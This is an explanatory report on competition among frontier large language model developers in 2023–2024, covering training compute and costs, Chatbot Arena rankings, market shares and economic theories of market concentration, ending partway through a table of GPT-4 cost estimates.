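# Competition among frontier large language model developers in 2023–2024: compute, data and distribution

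## Who was competing at the frontier in 2023 and 2024?

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or close to the highest capability available at the time. In early 2023 there was arguably only one, OpenAI of San Francisco. Less than two years later, users rated several companies' models almost equally, and more than a dozen companies had overtaken the model that gave OpenAI its lead. Customers' spending was much less evenly spread. Explanations of which companies could compete, and which earned money from it, usually focus on computing power, text and video that rivals cannot use, and existing channels for reaching customers.

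### How developers build, run and sell a model

Developers build an LLM by repeatedly adjusting a program until it can predict well what comes next in a very large amount of text. A program that does this well enough can also answer questions, write and code. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the model other developers measured theirs against in this period, in two stages. It first trained the model to predict the next word in documents from the public internet and licensed collections, then used human feedback on its answers to make it follow instructions. OpenAI reported that most of the model's ability came from the first stage and that the feedback did not improve its exam results.

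All of this is training, which a developer pays for once per model, at great expense. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Each answer costs little, but the total cost grows with the number of users.

Models read and write text in units called tokens. Google's chief executive, Pichai, and the head of its AI laboratory, Hassabis, equate one million tokens with over 700,000 words in *Our next-generation model*. A token is therefore, on average, a little shorter than an English word.

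Compute is the computing power that training or inference uses up, and researchers count it in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Take Llama 3.1 405B, from Facebook's owner Meta. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the company trained the model on over 15 trillion tokens, using more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The "405B" stands for 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

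6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so 16,000 of them would need nearly four weeks at full speed. Real runs take longer because chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives or other chips finish their work. Most large companies own a mix of older and newer chips, which analysts convert into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. An A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, counts as about a third of an H100.

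Developers were willing to buy chips on this scale because measurements had shown that a model's error falls predictably as its compute and data grow, a pattern known as scaling laws. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error from small models trained with 10,000 times less compute.

Once a model exists, its developer can keep it on its own servers or give it away. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as Llama, although the training data and methods may stay secret. (Many writers call such models "open source", which strictly speaking promises more.)

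Developers had broadly three sources of income: subscriptions, usage fees, and advertising on their other products. Consumers paid for subscriptions. At launch, GPT-4 was available in ChatGPT only to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Businesses paid per token to send requests to a model from their own software through an API. GPT-4 launched at 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, so a thousand-token question with a five-hundred-token answer cost 6 cents. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that Meta's main business is advertising on its social networks, not selling access to LLMs. Giving Llama away did not reduce Meta's advertising income and, if anything, helped the people who make content for those networks.

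### The developers

The competitors started with very different resources. The table shows each one's position by late 2024. The data column lists what a company held or could easily obtain, though it may not have trained on all of it.

| Developer | Main backer | Chips | Data of its own | Route to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Microsoft | Nvidia, in Microsoft's data centres | ChatGPT conversations, licensed text | ChatGPT subscriptions, API, Microsoft's products |
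| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | Alphabet, its owner | Google's own TPUs | Search, YouTube | Google's products, Gemini subscriptions, Google's cloud |
| Anthropic (US) | Amazon, Google | Amazon's and Google's own designs, Nvidia | No large platform | API, Amazon's and Google's clouds, Claude subscriptions |
| Meta (US) | Its own advertising income | Nvidia | Facebook and Instagram posts | Free weights, an assistant inside its apps |
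| xAI (US) | Elon Musk, private investors | Nvidia | Posts on X | X Premium subscriptions |
| Mistral (France) | Venture investors, Microsoft, Nvidia | Nvidia | No large platform | Open weights, API, cloud partners |
| Alibaba, maker of Qwen (China) | Its own retail and cloud business | Nvidia, within US export limits | Online shopping | Open weights, Alibaba's cloud |
| DeepSeek (China) | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Nvidia, within US export limits | No large platform | Open weights, low-priced API, free chatbot |

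Google came closest to having everything it needed in-house. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the design underlying today's LLMs, but according to Korinek and Vipra, the rapid rise of LLMs surprised the company. OpenAI had fewer assets of its own and relied on Microsoft, which had invested close to $14 billion by late 2024. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, focused mainly on business customers and committed in November 2024 to training future models on Amazon's chips, according to IoT Analytics' *The leading generative AI companies*.

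Meta's advantage was the reach of its apps. Engadget's *Llama 3.1 is Meta's latest salvo in the battle for AI dominance* describes an assistant that was already available in Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp by the summer of 2024. xAI could draw on X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also owns. InfoQ (2024) reported that xAI's Grok-2 used real-time information from X and was available to the site's paying subscribers.

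xAI was founded in March 2023 and reached third place in the rankings within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete in the market. Money does seem to have mattered, but xAI was also linked to a social network from the start, so it is a poor test of whether money alone is enough. Mistral is a somewhat better test. Former Meta and Alphabet employees founded it in 2023 without an existing platform, and it raised over $400 million that year, according to S&P Global (2024). It reached the group just behind the leaders and stayed there. Several Chinese start-ups, including Zhipu AI and 01 AI, also ranked close to the top by late 2024.

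### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other developer clearly matched it for most of a year. Meta's first Llama, released the previous month, was much less capable. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) called OpenAI the clear market leader as of mid-2023 and described Google's PaLM 2 as coming close to GPT-4. Google released Gemini 1.0, its replacement for PaLM 2, in December.

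GPT-4's lead ended in early 2024, though the exact date depends on the measure. Google (2024) announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February. Its mid-sized version, 1.5 Pro, could take in up to a million tokens at once, compared with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0, but at first only a limited group of developers and businesses could try it. Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) noted in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, was the first to beat GPT-4 consistently on benchmarks since GPT-4's release twelve months earlier. Those scores were Anthropic's own, but Anthropic also briefly held first place in the main public ranking by users that month.

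From then on the top position changed hands. OpenAI brought out GPT-4o on 13 May and Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. On 23 July Meta released Llama 3.1 405B and claimed that it was the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones. An outside measure largely bears this out. The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the model 128 points, level with GPT-4o and two below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It stood second of 67 models at its release. (By 2026 it had dropped to 169th of 248, and the best score on the index was 173.)

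xAI's Grok-2 followed on 13 August. Earlier that month Google had pushed OpenAI out of first place, and OpenAI took it back with an updated GPT-4o, something Korinek and Vipra say it did repeatedly.

On 12 September OpenAI opened another line of competition with o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Until then developers had improved their models mostly by using more compute for training, and o1 showed that they could also use more for inference. DeepSeek previewed a similar model after ten weeks, Alibaba after eleven and Google after fourteen, according to the dates in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024). OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, on 20 December but did not release it then. In the last week of the year DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with a reported training cost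 below $6 million, and Willison asked whether it was now the best available LLM.

### How the Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, a free website run by the research organisation LMSYS, ranked models by visitors' votes. A visitor typed in any request, and two anonymous models answered side by side. The visitor then voted for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and saw the models' names only after voting. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and about 1.8 million votes by the middle of August.

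To turn votes into a ranking, LMSYS uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests. It gives each LLM one number and chooses the numbers so that the win rates they imply fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. LMSYS had earlier used the Elo system from chess, which updates scores after each game, and it kept the chess scale. If Δ is model A's score minus model B's, then

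P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives the higher-scoring model odds of about ten to one. The formula doesn't account for ties. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) follows one common practice and counts a tie as half a win for each model.

Korinek and Vipra recorded the standings on 4 November 2024, when OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points. That lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 55% in head-to-head comparisons, calculated as 1/(1 + 10^(−37/400)). The last column below gives the same calculation for the others.

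| Model | Developer | Score | Expected win rate of ChatGPT-4o against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (September version) | OpenAI | 1340 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | Google DeepMind | 1303 | 55.3% |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 1290 | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | Anthropic | 1286 | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 1267 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4 (original, March 2023) | OpenAI | 1186 | 70.8% |

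After eighteen months of work, OpenAI led its own original GPT-4 (bottom row) by 154 points, but the older model would still have won about three comparisons in ten. Presumably many everyday requests were easy enough for either model, so people voted according to taste.

The style of a model's answers affects its ranking considerably. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS added the length and formatting of answers to its statistical model as separate factors, so that models would no longer get credit for longer or more heavily formatted answers. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Grok-2 fell from 2nd to 5th and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, which reversed their order. LMSYS warns that the correction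 may go too far, because a longer answer is sometimes also a better one. The four-point gap between xAI and Anthropic in November corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%, which is too close to even to be meaningful.

The votes also cover a narrow kind of use. In Chiang and colleagues' data, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, prompts averaged 95 tokens, and 77% of conversations were in English. A company that wanted a model to review long contracts or write software over many steps could learn little from these votes. The ranking also doesn't account for price. Voters seemed to care little for reasoning, since ChatGPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-ranked model in November 2024, more than seven weeks after o1-preview came out.

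A more serious criticism is that some developers could game the Arena's rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMSYS had let a few companies test several unpublished versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Its most extreme case, 27 private versions from Meta, dates from early 2025, but its data begin in January 2024. The paper also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Such data are useful because, in the paper's experiment, training on them raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has competing models on the Arena, and they disclose this. The practices they describe would favour the large closed developers, so the true gap between those developers' models and open-weight models may have been smaller than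 the scores imply.

Drift in voters' standards is less of a worry for the ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, so people were becoming harder to please. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The comparisons that make up the ranking therefore meant much the same in August 2024 as they had in January.

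The Arena is too imprecise to show whether Google or Anthropic was ahead in November 2024. The conclusion that the leading developers were close together is much safer, because Epoch AI's index, which does not use votes, also supports it.

### Level capability, unequal sales

By Korinek and Vipra's count, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on the Arena by November 2024. Willison counted 18 at the end of December, with 70 models between them. His list includes OpenAI, as well as Princeton University and the start-up Nexusflow, which further trained open-weight models released by larger companies, so somewhat fewer organisations had built a model of this standard from scratch. At the end of 2023, by Willison's count, only one organisation had a model of this standard.

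Sales were divided very differently. Williams (2023), in *NVIDIA, OpenAI & Microsoft leading in generative AI market*, reported an estimate by the market-research firm IoT Analytics of spending on models and the platforms that serve them. OpenAI received 39% in 2023, Microsoft 30%, Amazon's cloud business 8% and Google 7%. Because Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, Korinek and Vipra add the two companies' shares together, attributing 69% of spending to a single family of models. Meta had no share because Llama was free.

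The two halves of this contrast come from different years. OpenAI did have the best model at the end of 2023, which may explain its 69% share. The 2024 figures from the same source leave out ChatGPT, which the earlier ones included by Korinek and Vipra's reading, so OpenAI's 9% for 2024 is not evidence of a collapse. Microsoft had 39% that year, Amazon 19% and Google 15%. Nearly three-quarters of this spending therefore went through three companies that own large clouds, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon had a model of its own among the Arena's leaders.

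Korinek and Vipra found in November 2024 that OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue, which they attributed to its being first. That may well be part of the reason, but OpenAI could also train its models in Microsoft's data centres and sell to Microsoft's customers. Market shares alone are not enough to separate the effect of these advantages from that of an early start.

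## What does economic theory say about how many developers can survive?

Economists had long studied industries in which entry is expensive and rivals' products are hard to tell apart before several of them applied that work to LLM developers in 2023 and 2024. Most expected only a few developers to survive, but they gave different reasons, and those reasons imply different survivors.

### Costs and the break-even point

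Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three kinds. Pre-training, the long first stage of training, is a large fixed cost, the same however many customers the developer later has. Adapting the model to a particular area, such as health advice, is also a fixed cost, but a much smaller one because it takes less time, data and compute. Inference, which is running the trained model, is cheap. In November 2024 OpenAI charged $1 per 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o output, which was close to estimates of what it cost OpenAI to produce them.

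High fixed costs and low running costs create economies of scale, which means that the average cost per unit falls as a company sells more. Suppose (with invented numbers) that training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $5 per million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens must charge $15 per million to break even, because it has to recover $10 of training cost on each million. A developer that sells ten times as many needs to charge only $6. LLMs also have economies of scope, which means that one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. The same model can correct prose, plan a holiday and check code for mistakes, so its developer spreads the cost of training over all these uses.

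*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, puts the decision to train a model into one line:

(price − running cost) × expected lifetime usage ≥ training cost

At a price of $15, the developer in the example keeps $10 per million tokens and breaks even at exactly 100 trillion.

The same arithmetic limits the number of developers. Let M be the whole industry's yearly revenue minus running costs, and F the amount each developer must spend on training a year to stay at the frontier. If developers share M equally, at most M/F of them can break even. With M at $10 billion and F at $1 billion, ten can break even. The table shows how this limit changes over the next three years if F grows 2.4-fold a year and M either doubles or triples.

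| Year | F | M if it doubles yearly | Room for | M if it triples yearly | Room for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | $10bn | 10 | $10bn | 10 |
| 1 | $2.4bn | $20bn | 8 | $30bn | 12 |
| 2 | $5.8bn | $40bn | 6 | $90bn | 15 |
| 3 | $13.8bn | $80bn | 5 | $270bn | 19 |

According to Korinek and Vipra, rising training costs push the industry towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. Growing demand pushes the other way, and they consider it unclear which will grow faster. In the 2023 version of their paper, they had judged that training costs were not yet high enough to keep entrants out for long. The number of developers that can survive is very sensitive to the growth rate of F. One estimate they cite has spending on training compute rising 3.09-fold a year. At that rate, the ten developers would become two after three years if M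 doubled annually, or nine if it tripled. Demand seems to have kept up so far, since the number of developers at the frontier of quality and price rose from two to eight in about three years, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026).

M/F is only a rough limit. Developers don't share sales equally. If one of them took 69% of the margin, which was OpenAI's and Microsoft's combined share of spending in 2023, the remaining $3.1 billion in year 0 would support only three others. Some developers also don't need to break even on LLMs. Meta can pay for Llama out of its advertising income, and investors can cover a start-up's losses for years if they expect large profits later. M also depends on the number of developers, because more competition usually lowers prices.

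### Spending to outdo rivals

The break-even example takes F as given, but developers choose it, partly in response to each other. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) distinguishes two kinds of sunk cost, meaning money that a company can't get back if it leaves the market. Technology fixes some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient flour mill, and when it does, a bigger market has room for more companies. Companies choose other sunk costs, such as spending on advertising or research, which Sutton calls endogenous. In a bigger market it is profitable to spend more on winning customers from rivals, so spending grows along with sales and the number of companies need not rise.

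A textbook version of the argument makes this precise. N companies first choose the quality of their product and then how much to sell, and customers spend S in total. F rises in proportion to quality raised to the power γ, so making the product 1% better costs about γ% more. When all N products are equally good, each company earns S/N² before paying F. Companies stop improving quality when a little more of it would add as much to costs as to earnings, and new companies stop entering when earnings only just cover F:

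2S(N − 1)²/N³ = γF

S/N² = F

Putting the second equation into the first gives

(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

N does not depend on S. With γ = 4, N is about 3.7, so three companies can survive whether customers spend $1 billion or $1 trillion. In the larger market, each company spends a thousand times more on quality. With γ = 10, six can survive.

More developers survive when improving quality is expensive, because outspending a rival then gains little. Scaling laws make improvements in LLMs predictable, but each improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before, which suggests a high γ and a fairly crowded frontier. Fewer developers would survive if customers will pay far more for a slightly better model, for instance because it can finish a task at which the next-best model fails.

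Sutton's 1991 evidence came from twenty food and drink markets in six countries. His 1998 book on research spending is more relevant to AI. It uses a quantity called alpha, which, according to Vahaly's review, relates an entrant's potential profit to existing companies' research spending. If alpha is high, an industry can't stay divided among many small spenders, because a single large spender could profitably take their customers. Nobody seems to have estimated alpha for LLMs, and formal models of the industry are still fairly basic. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), for example, assumes the developer has no competitors and leaves competition to later work.

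### Price wars between near-identical models

If developers spend heavily on training and end up with equally good models, they can only compete on price. The standard economic theory of this situation is Bertrand competition, in which two companies sell the same product at the same running cost and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both developers have a running cost of $5 per million tokens and one charges $15, the other can take all its customers by charging $14.90. They keep undercutting each other until both charge $5, and neither recovers any of its training cost.

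Under Bertrand competition, two companies with equally good models are enough to push the price down to marginal cost. Customers benefit, but the developers can't recover what they spent on training. A company that foresaw this would not pay to train a second, equally good model. A price war is therefore not evidence that many developers can survive, since it lasts only until some of them run out of money or differentiate their products.

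Korinek and Vipra thought that the market in 2024 was close to this. Many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered running costs. There were signs that some prices were below cost, although Korinek and Vipra warn that this is hard to establish in a new industry. They see Llama as a case in which competition had pushed the price to zero. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemical paper, argues more generally that open-weight models drive prices towards running cost while infrastructure and staff remain enormously expensive, so the billions that developers spent on training bought no lasting advantage.

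Falling prices are weak evidence for the Bertrand model's prediction that competition pushes prices down to cost. The OECD calculates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But if running costs fell by the same percentage, developers kept the same percentage margin as before. The Bertrand model also assumes that either company could serve every customer. A developer short of chips has little reason to undercut a rival, because it couldn't handle the extra requests. The model further assumes that customers see the products as interchangeable. The Arena scores suggest that casual users nearly did, but a bank that has built software around one model may not.

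### Tipping

Korinek and Vipra worry most about what might follow the price war. Many of the markets that digital platforms now dominate began similarly, with one pioneer, a rush of entrants and years of losses. Investors accepted the losses because each hoped to back the winner. Eventually most companies gave up, and the one or few that remained earned monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. Korinek and Vipra attribute it to four forces that make an already large company stronger: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops, and users' inertia.

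Economies of scale and scope are about as strong for LLMs as for platforms, but the cost of staying at the frontier rises much faster. Korinek and Vipra suspect that this rising cost explains several deals in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own LLM, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. As with platforms, people tend to stay with a chatbot they know, which makes it much harder for a rival to attract them.

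Network effects, by contrast, are much weaker for LLMs, and this seems to be the most important difference between the two kinds of market. A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a social network does. A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when a neighbour signs up. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with everyone still on it, so a rival network has to persuade whole groups to move, whereas a rival to ChatGPT can win users one at a time. OpenAI might still create network effects by turning ChatGPT into a platform for other companies' software. Korinek and Vipra regard custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outsiders adapt for particular uses, as a possible first step. Data feedback loops exist in both markets, but user data are not the main source of improvement in LLMs.

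Unlike platforms, LLMs can help build their own successors, because they help to write the software that developers use to make the next LLM. Google announced in October 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. A developer with a better internal model could therefore improve its next model faster, and its lead would grow with each generation. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help might give its owner a monopoly.

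A leading developer can use its own AI tools to speed up its research and extend its lead only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly, as Korinek and Vipra point out. Its tools must also be clearly better than those its rivals can use. When several developers have similar models, or sell their best ones to anyone through an API, everyone's research speeds up and no one gets ahead. The leader's advantage from its own tools is therefore weakest in a market like that of late 2024. It would matter a great deal if one developer made a breakthrough and kept it in-house.

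### Vertical integration

The LLM market can also become concentrated when companies use their power in other markets to gain power in this one. Vertical integration means that one company controls successive stages of production. A developer can integrate upstream with suppliers of chips, cloud computing or data, and downstream with makers of products that use its models. Google did both, with its own chips upstream and Gmail and its office software downstream. An exclusive contract can have much the same effect as ownership. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider while also developing its own models, and Korinek and Vipra think it could have used this position to cripple OpenAI. Doing so would have been expensive for Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI.

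The general concern is foreclosure, in which an integrated company denies its rivals an input or a sales channel, or offers it only on poor terms. For example, a company might let its own developer train on its users' posts but block everyone else's web crawlers.

Integration can also make products cheaper or better. If a cloud company and a developer both have market power, each adds its own profit margin to the price. A single company would add only one margin and would often sell more at a lower price. A cloud company may also hesitate to build a data centre around one developer's needs if that developer could later threaten to leave unless it gets a discount. Owning the developer reduces that risk. So an integrated developer's success isn't by itself evidence of foreclosure, because its costs may simply be lower.

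### Old assets and new models

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, also expected a handful of large companies to dominate, but they started from the question of who profits from an invention. They used the economist David Teece's 1986 framework, in which the answer depends on how easily others can copy the invention and who controls the complementary assets, the other things a company needs to earn money from it. When copying is easy and those assets are scarce, their owners collect most of the profit, even if someone else had the idea. For example, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than twenty years after patents on its formulation expired, because they have brands and distribution.

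Patents offer little protection for LLMs. Google's researchers published the Transformer, much AI research may be too abstract to patent, and patent offices work slowly compared with the field. Secrecy works better, since developers can hide their models' parameters, their data and a good deal of practical knowledge about making large training runs succeed. Azoulay and colleagues accept that secrecy gave the leaders considerable protection at the time of writing, but they expect it to fade as employees move between companies.

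Azoulay and colleagues' main evidence is the leak of Meta's first Llama model. On 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began accepting requests for access, a copy of the model's parameters appeared on the message board 4chan. Within a month outsiders had published improved versions, and a leaked Google memo soon argued that no developer had a "moat". By the end of the year, 30% of the new LLMs from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. This shows that many people could improve a good model once they had it, but not that they could have trained one. The leaked Llama was also well below the frontier. Azoulay and colleagues themselves note that the leak did not stop customers from adopting the leaders' closed models.

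They list six complementary assets:

- the chips, software and networks for training
- the capacity to serve a finished model to large numbers of users
- safety and governance work
- benchmarks
- training data that are not public
- data from users' interactions with the model

The barriers on this list are not equally strong. Capacity to serve users was clearly scarce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that the company did not try to maximise use of its products, partly because it lacked chips. Benchmarks look like a much weaker barrier, since an outside research group ran the most-watched ranking of the period and included start-ups' models. Safety work would keep competitors out mainly if the law required a lot of it. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

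Complementary assets such as data centres, text and distribution keep newcomers out only when their owners refuse to share them. A start-up doesn't have to own a data centre if several cloud companies compete to rent it one, and it can license text or sell through someone else's cloud. If the owners charge so much that they take most of the profit, the newcomer survives but earns little.

Azoulay and colleagues see one likely way out, a large "rogue" company that gives its models away, and they had Meta in mind. Such a company might benefit when outsiders improve its models, when researchers want to work for it, or when free models increase demand for its other products. They compare this to Google's Android, which made smartphones cheaper and more widely available, but they note that Android did not lead to a wave of new smartphone operating systems. Free models help companies that build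 applications but reduce M for everyone who sells models, so fewer developers may be able to afford F.

A company that gives its models away can also stop doing so. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, explain why with a two-period model. A developer sells to a business that adapts its LLM, and a competing developer arrives in the second period. Openness makes the LLM easier to adapt, but some of what the developer discloses also makes it easier to switch to the competitor. If the business learns little from experience with the first LLM, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and accepts that it will lose the customer. If the business learns more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the developer discloses less. If learning is very strong, the customer's own experience ties it to the LLM, so the developer can lower its fee and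 disclose somewhat more again. As Xu and colleagues note, Meta launched Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing its weights. By then, however, Meta was no longer the only large company giving models away. Outsiders had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by August 2026.

### Do more users make a better model?

Korinek and Vipra, like Azoulay and colleagues, include data feedback loops among the forces that favour large developers. In Google Maps, for example, more drivers provide more data, which improves the traffic predictions and attracts more drivers. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, work out when such a loop protects the leader. In their model, two companies compete on price in every period. A product's value to customers is its basic value plus an amount that rises, up to a ceiling, with the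 number of periods in which the company has already sold it. If the products and the learning curves are identical, the company with more data wins, and each win increases its advantage.

A newcomer can still overtake a leader that has more data if the newcomer can eventually get more out of its own. Suppose the leader's product is worth $100 to each customer and can't improve any further. The newcomer's is worth $75 and has a ceiling of $110, and each period of sales closes half of the remaining gap. Its value then goes from $75 to $92.50, $101.25 and about $105.60. If the leader sells at cost, the newcomer must sell at $25 below cost in the first period and $7.50 below in the second, so it needs someone willing to cover a loss of $32.50 per customer. It makes a small profit in the third period and recovers its losses by the seventh, ignoring interest.

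Gans (2024) argues in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that a feedback loop can favour the company that is behind when the returns to extra data fall quickly enough, a point Korinek and Vipra use to qualify their own argument. For example, if two products now worth $98 and $75 can each reach at most $100, and another period of sales closes half of each gap, the first gains $1 and the second $12.50. The laggard gains much more from each new customer, so it has a stronger reason to offer discounts. In Hagiu and Wright's model, this is still not enough to beat a leader with the same learning curve. Outside the model, a laggard can often find some customers in its home market, in a specialist field or through an existing product, and then catch up quickly. That makes a data monopoly less likely, but it also makes a price war more likely because the two products become closer in quality.

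Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning from all users and learning about one user. A Nest thermostat gradually adapts to its owner, and a replacement would have to start again, so the longer the owner has had it, the more they lose by switching. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations could discourage switching in the same way, even if those conversations never improve the model for anyone else.

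Gans also distinguishes training data, which is used to build a system, from the data the system needs for each answer, such as a customer's own records. Training data mainly affects who can enter the market, while the data needed for each answer mainly affects the quality and price of existing products. Gans argues that companies are reluctant to sell training data because the buyer might use it to replace the seller. How long any advantage lasts therefore depends largely on whether companies can buy data from one another.

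### Telling the theories apart

Counting the surviving developers can't show which theory is right, because Sutton's escalation, a shake-out after a price war and control of complementary assets could each leave three or four. Azoulay and colleagues forecast a concentrated market, but they also allow that the decisive assets may not have appeared yet, in which case newcomers would come to dominate the market. That makes their forecast hard to refute, so it is more useful to check their claim about which assets matter. The table lists the evidence that would count against each prediction.

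| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Spending escalates with the market, so the number of developers stays small (Sutton) | Revenue multiplies while training budgets stay flat, or the number of frontier developers grows in step with revenue |
| Near-identical models sell at running cost (Bertrand) | Developers with closely matched models earn enough over running costs to pay for training, year after year |
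| The market tips to one or a few developers (Korinek and Vipra) | First place in sales keeps changing hands, and large numbers of customers move each time |
| Better models speed up the leader's next one (Korinek and Vipra) | Rivals match each new model as quickly as they matched the one before, or faster |
| Owners of complementary assets keep newcomers in a minor role (Azoulay and colleagues) | A developer that rents its chips and has no large platform stays at the frontier and keeps a large share of the profit |
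| Data feedback loops favour laggards when returns fall fast (Gans) | Extra user data keep improving the leader's model as much as they improve smaller rivals' models |

The tipping prediction is especially hard to test because price wars among digital platforms often lasted many years before most competitors gave up. Fierce competition in 2024 was therefore compatible with both a lasting contest and a later monopoly. Evidence on complementary assets should arrive sooner, because researchers can check who had the chips, data and sales channels in 2023 and 2024 and how well their models did.

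## What did frontier compute cost, and who had it?

The evidence is most complete for compute, because chips are easier to count than data or customer loyalty. But developers published few figures in 2023 and 2024, and most of the numbers are outsiders' estimates based on hardware prices, electricity use and leaked accounts.

### Three ways to cost a model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated what developers spent on 41 models, each of which was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Their preferred method is amortisation, which charges a training run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, plus the electricity. AI chips lose value mainly because newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps 72% of its value after a year, which leads to a simple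 approximation:

hardware cost of a run ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip's value includes its share of the server and network around it. A year has 8,760 hours, and the value falls at a yearly rate of 0.32.

A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. The most complete method adds the cost of experiments before the final run and the pay of researchers and engineers.

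In a hypothetical example, a developer buys 10,000 new chips at $25,000 each, for a total of $250 million, and trains a model on them for 90 days. The chips lose about $20 million in value during the run, and renting them at $2 an hour each would have cost $43 million. Journalists could fairly quote any of these three amounts as the model's cost.

The choice of method affects the trend much less. Amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and the end of 2023 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and rental costs grew 2.5-fold. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is hard to estimate, raises the amortised rate to about 3-fold. That is close to the faster rate that Korinek and Vipra cite, at which far fewer developers can break even.

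If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive training run would pass $1 billion by the start of 2027. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, provides a rough check on the trend. Epoch AI assumes OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about $400 million at rental prices, or perhaps $200 million amortised. On the trend, a run two years after GPT-4 would cost about $230 million, so costs seem to have kept rising at about the same pace.

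Cottier and colleagues attribute 44% of the amortised cost of an average final training run to chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network that connects them and 9% to electricity. In the four models whose full development cost they studied, staff accounted for 29–49% of the total (including equity), hardware for 47–64% and electricity for 2–6%.

### What GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cost

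Cost figures for GPT-4, for example, differ widely. The table gives Cottier and colleagues' estimates, except in the second and fourth rows, which apply their averages and ranges to GPT-4.

| What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final training run, amortised hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Final training run at cloud rental prices | about $80 million |
| Amortised hardware for all experiments and training | $90 million |
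| Whole development, including staff | roughly $140–190 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

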